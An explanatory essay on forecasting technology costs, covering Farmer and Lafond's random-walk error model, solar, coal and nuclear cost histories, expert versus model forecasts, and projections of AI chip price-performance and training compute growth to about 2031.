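Nagy and colleagues' forecasts started from a fitted trend line. When the latest price was above the line, as it was for solar power in 2009, the forecast dropped sharply in its first year to get back to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest price instead. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

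log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. A bad year raises the whole future path. Farmer and Lafond found that this approach gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the past m yearly changes in log cost. The intermediate values cancel out, so the average equals the total change over those m years divided by m. Only the first and last points affect the slope of the forecast, though the points between them matter for estimating K.

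The forecast log cost τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. This forecast can be wrong in two ways.

- **Future shocks.** Each of the next τ years brings a shock with variance K². If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to τK².
- **A wrong drift.** An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

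The past shocks that distort the drift are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts of the error are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. At shorter horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove.

The forecaster also has to estimate K, which adds a lot of uncertainty when there are few data points. The expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K², rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. This factor is 2 for five yearly changes and 1.12 for twenty.

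### How well the predicted errors matched

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Using six years of data at a time (m = 5), they made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. They divided each error by the estimate of K for that technology, which let them pool errors from products as different as milk and memory chips.

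The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it allows. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlated shocks. In their corrected model, part of each shock carries over into the next year:

yearly change = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is the new shock in year t, and θ (theta) is the share of it that repeats the next year. If θ is positive, bad years tend to follow bad years, so shocks cancel out less. One likely source of this pattern is that many records are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year makes successive changes correlated.

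For long series and horizons, the correction multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it best matched the observed errors. That value nearly doubles the variance and widens the forecast ranges by 38%.

With that value, the predicted errors agreed with the real ones at almost every horizon from one to 20 years. At one and two years, the predicted errors were slightly too small, but by no more than chance could explain. The spread of errors matched as well. In simulations of the corrected model, about one in five datasets departed from the predicted distribution by more than the real data did.

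Some of this agreement is built in, since Farmer and Lafond chose θ to produce it, but a single value working across 20 horizons is still impressive. A bigger worry is that when they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the data. Something besides year-to-year correlation, such as a drift that changes from time to time, may be making the errors larger.

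The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that they tended to be too optimistic, with costs falling more slowly than predicted.

#### Fast technologies are harder to predict

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks (K). The fitted relationship was K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly logarithmic rate of improvement, and it explained 87% of the variation in K.

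US milk production improved by 2% a year with a K of 0.02, and DRAM by 45% a year with a K of 0.38. A ten-year forecast for milk that uses the full record and assumes independent shocks has a 95% range of about 14% either side of the middle value. For DRAM, the same method gives a range from a fourteenth of the middle value to 14 times it.

### A worked example

Take a product that costs $100 today, with a cost that falls at a logarithmic rate of 10% a year and K = 0.15. These are close to Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels. Suppose the forecaster has 20 past yearly changes. Five years ahead, the error variance is

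0.15² × (5 + 25/20) = 0.0225 × 6.25 = 0.141

The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 0.375. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the middle forecast, and e^(1.96 × 0.375) is 2.1, so the actual cost should be within a factor of 2.1 of the forecast. The last column below uses θ = 0.63. For simplicity, both ranges treat K as known.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast | Standard deviation | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
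| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $61 | 0.375 | $29–$126 | $23–$159 |
| 10 | $37 | 0.581 | $12–$115 | $8–$169 |
| 20 | $14 | 0.949 | $2–$87 | $1–$168 |

Over longer periods, forecasters can be more confident that the product will get cheaper but less sure by how much. With correlated shocks, the chance that it will cost more than it does today is 15% after five years and 6% after twenty. But the range of forecast costs at twenty years spans a factor of more than 150.

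#### What a century of data adds

A longer record reduces only the error from misestimating the drift. In the next table, shocks are independent and only m changes, from 20 to 100.

| Years ahead | Standard deviation, m = 20 | Standard deviation, m = 100 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.344 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.581 | 0.497 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.735 | 23% |

So eighty extra years of data barely improve a five-year forecast. Even an infinitely long record would reduce its error by only 11%.

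These gains also require the drift to have been constant all century. Suppose costs fell by 5% a year for the first 80 years and by 10% for the last 20, and the faster rate continues. The century's average is 6%, so a twenty-year forecast based on it would be 2.2 times too high even without shocks. Its typical error would be 1.09 on the same scale, worse than the 0.949 from using only the last 20 years. The five-year forecast would also be slightly worse.

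The hindcasts can't show whether real drifts stay constant for that long. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they raised m from 4 to 16, by about as much as a constant drift would imply, but only five technologies had enough data for m = 35. For computing, they cite Nordhaus's study and the 2011 rejection of constant exponential growth as signs that Moore's law may hold only over periods of 50 years or less.

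### Coal, nuclear and solar power

Farmer and Lafond use three ways of making electricity to show how much drifts can differ. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no clear trend. After inflation, coal costs roughly what it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two to three times more expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. The price of solar panels fell 2,330-fold, from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

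Coal power combines a commodity, coal, with a technology, the power plant. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also draws this distinction. Plants became cheaper to build until about 1980, then more expensive. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity. If coal never gets cheaper and plants don't burn it more efficiently, the total cost can't fall by more than a factor of 2.5, however cheap the plants become. Doubling their efficiency would halve the fuel cost, but that would be a one-time saving.

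Costs do not always fall with experience. Atouife and Jenkins describe nuclear power as a case of negative learning, in which costs rose as countries built more reactors, although South Korea seems to have achieved some local learning.

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices to forecast prices up to 2030. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction for correlated shocks, their estimate would have been about 1%.

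This forecast's middle path implies a price of about $0.34 per watt in 2023, in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical price of $0.26 for that year, so the forecast was about 30% too high but well inside its 95% range. This supports the method, but the range was so wide that it would also have included a price four times higher or lower than the forecast.

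Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar production did much worse. They noted that past growth, if it continued, could bring solar energy to 20% of the world's energy use by 2027, but cautioned that production is more likely than cost to leave an exponential path. In 2024 solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The optimistic International Energy Agency scenario they cited for comparison, in which panels supply 16% of electricity by 2050, now looks too low.

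### Models against experts

The main alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts. Farmer and Lafond report that US experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that past reviews found many expert forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with the actual result too often outside the range the experts gave.

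Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. They generated the model forecasts as if from various past years and scored both sets against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer.

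However, both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a sector-wide change in energy, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. Because such a change affects many energy technologies at once, six results that all miss in the same direction may provide little more evidence than one independent result. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, similarly notes that the study covers a particular period and correlated technologies in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

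The errors here are also in the opposite direction from those in Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts, which expected too much progress. Neither study alone is a good reason to adjust future forecasts upwards or downwards.

The experts' more consistent fault is probably overconfidence. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of ten technologies for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Given the experts' record, this is a reason to widen their ranges.

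Experts may do better with a different task. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. They then projected costs using the rates at which similar technologies had become cheaper. In a retrospective test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. The method is useful for new technologies, which have no long cost record to extend. But overlap is a lenient test, since a wide enough range would overlap with almost any cost.

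### Costs with a floor

Baumgärtner and Farmer complain that many forecasts of renewable costs were wrong because forecasters overfitted their models and didn't test them properly on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For their own forecasts, they collected about 20,000 data points on solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68, and modelled each part of the cost separately.

In 1980 solar power cost more than ten times as much as wind power. Solar panels and the rest of the installation both got cheaper by about 12% a year from 1990. Wind turbines got cheaper by 4% a year, but the rest of the installation didn't get cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They forecast that in 2050 wind power will cost $43 per megawatt-hour and solar power about $8.

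A single trend line would easily miss such a floor. Suppose half of a product's $100 cost falls by 4% a year and the other half never changes. The total falls by 2% a year at first. The table compares the cost projected at that rate with the actual cost.

| Years ahead | Trend forecast | Actual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $82 | $84 |
| 25 | $61 | $68 |
| 50 | $37 | $57 |

After ten years the forecast looks excellent, so a hindcast over that horizon would give no warning of the error at fifty.

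The solar forecast is weakened by the fact that growth in solar and wind must slow before around 2036, when they would supply all of the world's useful energy at current growth rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if costs follow Wright's law, solar power would cost $12–15 in 2050 instead of $8. The two laws have been hard to tell apart in past data, but here Wright's law gives a cost at least 50% higher.

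### Progress in steps

The random walk also assumes that progress arrives in fairly regular yearly amounts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found a much less even pattern in 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of each year's products exceeded. They counted a rise of more than 26% in the highest level so far as a substantial advance.

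In 29 capabilities chosen for close study, 78% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year contributed 79% of the improvement on average.

Their method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Any record series moves in steps, and a period chosen because it starts with a large gain will usually have smaller gains afterwards. Still, a first-year share of 79% is far above the one-third that steady progress would give. This unevenness matters most for forecasts one or two years ahead, where a single step can determine the result. Farmer and Lafond's simulations suggest that occasional large shocks make less difference at longer horizons.

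M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the steps. They forecast 204 capabilities, each from its own past record, then added 20 measures of the market, including competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale. The extra information did not improve the forecasts. Better data on prices and sales might, but there is currently no good way to predict the next step from a product catalogue.

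### Limits of the test

Only nine technologies have enough data to test forecasts 20 years ahead, although the hindcasts include 6,391 forecasts in total. Based on the lengths of their records, these nine supply 121 forecasts at that horizon, including 54 for US milk and 25 for transistors and DRAM combined. Many of these forecasts overlap, so they aren't independent. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall results, but this weighting adds no evidence about technologies with short records.

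About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so these series end just before the 1973 oil crisis sharply raised the cost of the raw materials for chemicals. Forecasts that extended into the crisis would probably have been much less accurate.

Like most published trends, this sample has some survivorship bias. Farmer and Lafond added to it by removing 13 other technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. The effect on the results is unclear, since the method would correctly extend a steady rise in costs. It would have more trouble with technologies whose costs fell for years and then stopped falling, which this filter is more likely to remove.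 Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the test with random halves of the sample, but that can't correct for a bias that affects both halves.

Their model doesn't include trend breaks either. They argue that the data contain real breaks, so the observed errors already include their effects, and that these breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. This argument is reasonable for the average technology over a decade or so, but weaker for a technology that has had unusually large breaks.

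Computing appears to fit Farmer and Lafond's model poorly. By Nordhaus's figures, the price of computation fell at an average logarithmic rate of 36% a year from 1945 to 1985, then at 74% for the next ten years. For a technology improving by 36% a year, Farmer and Lafond's relationship between the rate of improvement and the size of shocks gives annual shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.30. With 40 years of data and correlated shocks, a ten-year forecast made in 1985 would have had a standard deviation of 1.4 in the logarithm of price. The actual error was 3.8, or 2.7 standard deviations. Under the model, a miss this large should happen about once in 140 forecasts, but Nordhaus's series has room for only about six ten-year forecasts after 1945.

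## Five-year forecasts of AI chips and training compute

Forecasts about AI often start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the largest language models, it has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Price-performance grew less than half as fast in every period of Nordhaus's series. Another five years at this rate would multiply training compute by 5⁵, or about 3,100. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year, which compounds to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold over five years.

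### Price, spending and time

Developers can increase training compute by getting more computation for each dollar, by buying more chips, or by running them for longer:

training compute = operations per second per dollar × dollars' worth of chips × training time in seconds

The table combines Epoch AI's latest growth rates for price-performance and training time. The spending row is whatever growth remains after those two.

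| Part | Growth per year | Gain over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 7.3-fold |
| Value of the chips in one training run | 2.4-fold | 79-fold |
| Training time | 1.4-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 3,100-fold |

Century-long graphs like Nordhaus's and Jurvetson's cover only the first row. An earlier Epoch AI estimate that price-performance grows 35% a year implies a 4.5-fold increase over five years. A five-year forecast of training compute based on either rate would be 400 to 700 times too low if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

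Epoch AI also finds that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending. It estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. This rate already includes growth in training time, because the cost of a run depends on how long it uses the chips (2.4 × 1.4 is about 3.4). Multiplying 3.5 by the rates for price-performance and training time therefore counts training time twice and gives 7.3-fold a year, well above the observed 5.

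Epoch AI also splits the growth in training compute into physical quantities. Since 2018, chip speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips per run 1.69-fold, and training time 1.53-fold. But faster chips can also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as powerful as its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so price-performance improved only 37-fold.

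### What the 49% measures

Epoch AI calculates the 49% from 24 chips sold between 2023 and 2025, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. It uses estimated purchase prices for the chips, excluding servers. For performance, it multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, much as Jim Gray did in 1999. A chip that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 scores the same at both. This removes most of the artificial growth that falling precision added to Jurvetson's data points for AI chips.

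It doesn't remove all of it. The table below compares the GB300 with the H100, using Nvidia's published speeds. Epoch AI's figures imply 2025 prices of about $42,000 for the GB300 and $26,000 for the H100.

| Precision | H100, trillion operations a second | GB300, trillion operations a second | Gain per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 67 | 80 | 0.7-fold |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,500 | 1.6-fold |
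| 8-bit | 1,979 | 5,000 | 1.6-fold |
| 4-bit | 1,979 (no faster than at 8 bits) | 15,000 | 4.7-fold |

On Epoch AI's measure, the gain is 2.3-fold. The GB300's score evidently comes from its 4-bit circuits, since multiplying speed by bit width gives 60,000 at 4 bits (15,000 × 4) but 40,000 at 8 or 16 bits. Developers who train at 8 or 16 bits gain less, and for them the GB300 is no faster than the slightly older GB200, which costs about 12% less.

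From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. If the GB300's score used its 8-bit speed, the gain would be 2.1-fold, or 31% a year. The fitted rate of 49% is higher than 40% partly because performance per dollar was unusually high in the first quarter of 2023.

Our World in Data's 32-bit chart would show a decline from the H100 to the GB300, because the GB300 delivers less 32-bit performance per dollar. The chart covers only GPUs that trained a major AI model or were designed for machine learning.

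Average performance per dollar also depends on the mix of chips. Google and Amazon design their own and pay manufacturers to make them, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay, without the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. If a fifth of all spending moved from the GB300 to chips with the TPU's performance per dollar, the average would rise by about 30% without any new technology. Customers who rent the chips from Google might not benefit from that increase.

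#### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The price of a given chip fell only slightly in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. But chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, because buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300 and is more expensive but much faster.

Rental prices moved differently because they also depend on electricity, competition and demand. Amazon cut the hourly price of its H100 machines by up to 44% in June 2025, then raised the price of reserving some similar machines by about 15% in January 2026. Price-performance measured from rental prices would have nearly doubled in one month, then partly reversed seven months later.

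Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025. Nvidia has since started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but hadn't booked any Rubin sales by July 2026, according to Epoch AI. The surge in memory prices may also have raised the cost of making AI chips, so it would be risky to assume that 2026 repeated the 91% gain.

Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% a year around the 49% estimate doesn't allow for future shocks. Farmer and Lafond's error formula, with shocks typical of such a fast-improving technology and less than three years of data, puts the five-year change between 0.7-fold (a decline) and 80-fold.

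### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that compute trends have predictive value because they follow from hardware economics. They also complain that too few AI forecasts have resolved to show how reliable the forecasting methods are. Ajeya Cotra's forecast is one of the few that have resolved.

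In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when developers could afford enough computation to train AI that would transform the economy. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that the number would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025.

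Two years later she decided that her starting figure for hardware had been almost ten times too low. Newer chips were about 2.5 times better than the one she had used, big companies paid about 2.5 times less than the public rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these give a factor of 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). She kept the same growth rate, so the correction raised her 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. She also thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely after a fall in technology shares.

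In a forecasting tournament the same year, superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, answered similar questions. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. The last column below gives rough estimates for 2025, with costs and operations per dollar in 2020 dollars.

| | Cotra, 2020 (for 2025) | Cotra, 2022 (for 2025) | Superforecasters, 2022 (for 2024) | Estimate for 2025 |
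| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1–2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $1 billion, but less likely | $35 million | $450 million |
| Operations in the largest run | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The last figure is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The estimates above it assume that a developer uses chips at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for four years, and that servers, buildings and electricity double the cost of the chips. An H100 at $28,000 then delivers about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which puts the cost of training Grok 4 at about $560 million, or $450 million in 2020 dollars. The upper end of the hardware range is for a GB200.

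Cotra's 2020 forecast of the largest training run was only 20% too low, because two errors nearly cancelled out. She expected developers to spend about twice as much as they did, but to get only a third to a fifth as much computation per dollar. Her 2022 revision raised the estimate of computation per dollar, probably by too much. Combined with her original spending forecast of $1 billion, the revised estimate implies almost eight times the compute of Grok 4.

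These scores depend on the method of calculation. Hadshar used a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI and found that both hardware forecasts were already wrong and that Cotra's was bound to end up closer. This implies that the estimate had already passed 3.8 × 10¹⁸. The two calculations probably treat overheads or chip lifetimes differently.

The superforecasters did much worse on spending. Their forecast of $35 million was already too low by 2023, even though they made it two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. Many of them multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while Cotra worked backwards from what large technology companies could afford. The tournament also asked about the retail price of a processor, so the hardware figures aren't strictly comparable.

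*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected that her forecast of doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% growth a year, was too optimistic. So far the forecast looks slightly pessimistic, since Epoch AI's two estimates are 35% and 49% a year. But Cotra meant the rate to hold for decades, and the critic mainly worried that progress would slow later.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. But she greatly underestimated improvements in training methods. She expected them to cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.3 each year, while the post puts the actual factor at 3. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold reduction instead of 3.7-fold, so even with a perfect forecast of training compute, her date for transformative AI would have been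 far too late.

### Epoch AI's projections and the missing data

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI modelled the limits of GPU performance using data on 1,948 GPUs. They predicted that transistors would stop shrinking and end progress in GPU speed between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 passed the low end of that range in 2025, at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴. The predicted dates haven't arrived, so it is too early to judge the rest of the forecast. The GB300 is only about 20% faster than the H100 at 32 bits but much faster at lower precision, so 32-bit speed could stop growing with little effect on AI developers.

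A second projection has held up so far. In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030, which would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 4-fold growth a year, that figure would reach 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4.

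If training compute grows 5-fold a year, the largest run should have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known. The leading developers don't publish their training compute, so either growth has slowed or someone has trained a model with more compute without disclosing it.

The hardware for a larger training run exists. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it could perform 4 × 10²⁷ operations in under three months. But a company may also use its chips for experiments or to serve customers, and outsiders can't tell how much of the computing power goes to training one model.

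The first part of the split is the easiest to check in late 2026, because reported sales give a rough idea of chip prices. Company accounts show total investment but not the cost of a training run. Epoch AI has estimated training time for only 38 of the largest models since 2020.

### When longer training stops helping

Training time will probably be the first part to stop growing. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate g, a run of length L achieves a result proportional to

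L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training time stops growing then and the other factors keep growing at the same rates, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year. The five-year gain from late 2026 would be about 690-fold instead of 3,100-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, possibly by adding some partway through a run, but their spending would have to grow even faster.

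### How long can spending keep growing?

#### Capital

Epoch AI's sales data show that total spending on AI chips has already slowed. These figures are in 2025 dollars:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth from the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $39 billion | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold |

The jump in price-performance in 2025 partly hid this slowdown, because buyers got nearly twice as much computation for each dollar.

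Spending on the largest training run can grow faster than total spending for a while, but the projected costs soon become extreme. Cottier and Rahman estimated in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) that the cost of the largest models was growing 2.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold. If costs rise from Grok 4's $560 million at the higher rate, the largest run in 2030 would cost about $290 billion, more than the whole world spent on AI chips in 2025. At the lower rate, it would cost about $100 billion.

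Cotra put the ceiling on spending at about 1% of the largest economy's output, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. For the United States, that is now roughly $300 billion. She expected a final training run to cost about $100 billion in 2040. If the recent trend continued, the cost would reach $100 billion about ten years sooner.

In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding. Forecasters disagree about how soon this will stop them. Some in the 2022 tournament thought spending couldn't keep rising for many more years, while Cotra argued that large technology companies could borrow up to half their market value. Spending has kept rising since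 then, as the optimists expected, but it started from much smaller sums.

#### Power

AI chips in use needed over 10 gigawatts by January 2026, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Getting enough power to a single site is the more immediate problem. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that it doubled every nine months over a longer period.

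At the faster rate, compute would grow 380-fold in five years. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt, so even if chips become twice as energy-efficient every two years, a site that grew this much would need about 67 gigawatts. That is about twice the highest demand ever recorded in New York State, so developers will almost certainly have to spread their largest training runs over several sites.

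Construction plans point to slower growth well before then. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the next two years are easier to forecast than the following three. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but the seven-month trend would require about 6 million. By then, a training run on the fivefold trend would need about 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations, which would take all of Hyperion more than seven months.

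#### Chips and memory

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from 6-fold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI doesn't find the further slowdown statistically significant and suggests it could be a lull before the release of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Memory makers expect the memory shortage to last for years, which would make it harder to produce more AI chips. But the supply of AI chips was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second. The combined computing power of these shipments doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

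Total chip supply alone won't stop the largest training run from growing 5-fold a year. Grok 4 used about 0.3% of what 15 million H100s could compute in a year at 40% of peak speed. If training compute grew 5-fold a year and the world's supply 2.5-fold, that share would double annually and reach about 9% after five years. That isn't impossible, but a company would need a very large part of the world's chips.

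If the share stayed constant instead, training compute would grow about 100-fold in five years. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but the limits on training time and site size make a gain of 100-fold to 700-fold more plausible than one of 3,100-fold.

### Where the data start

The choice of data can matter as much as any of these limits. In an earlier analysis of training compute, Epoch AI left out two versions of AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, because most of their compute went into simulated games. Including just those two would have made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

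A more extreme example comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. This doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for that long, as METR (2026) stresses in a note on the measure's limitations. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) fitted trends from different starting years:

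| Data from | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 640-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16,000-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.5 million-fold |

The longest horizon in that release was 5 hours and 20 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Five years of growth at the slowest rate would extend it to tasks that take a person about 1.7 working years. At the fastest rate, it would reach 4,000 working years.

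Both starting dates are defensible. The longer series includes more models and is less sensitive to any one of them. The shorter series may reflect a real change, since developers began training models to reason at length in 2024. Newer models can't yet show which date is better, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

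The data can also change afterwards. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If the correction took 20% off the last point of a two-year trend and nothing off the first, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93 days, and the five-year gain would fall from 1.5 million-fold to about 860,000-fold.
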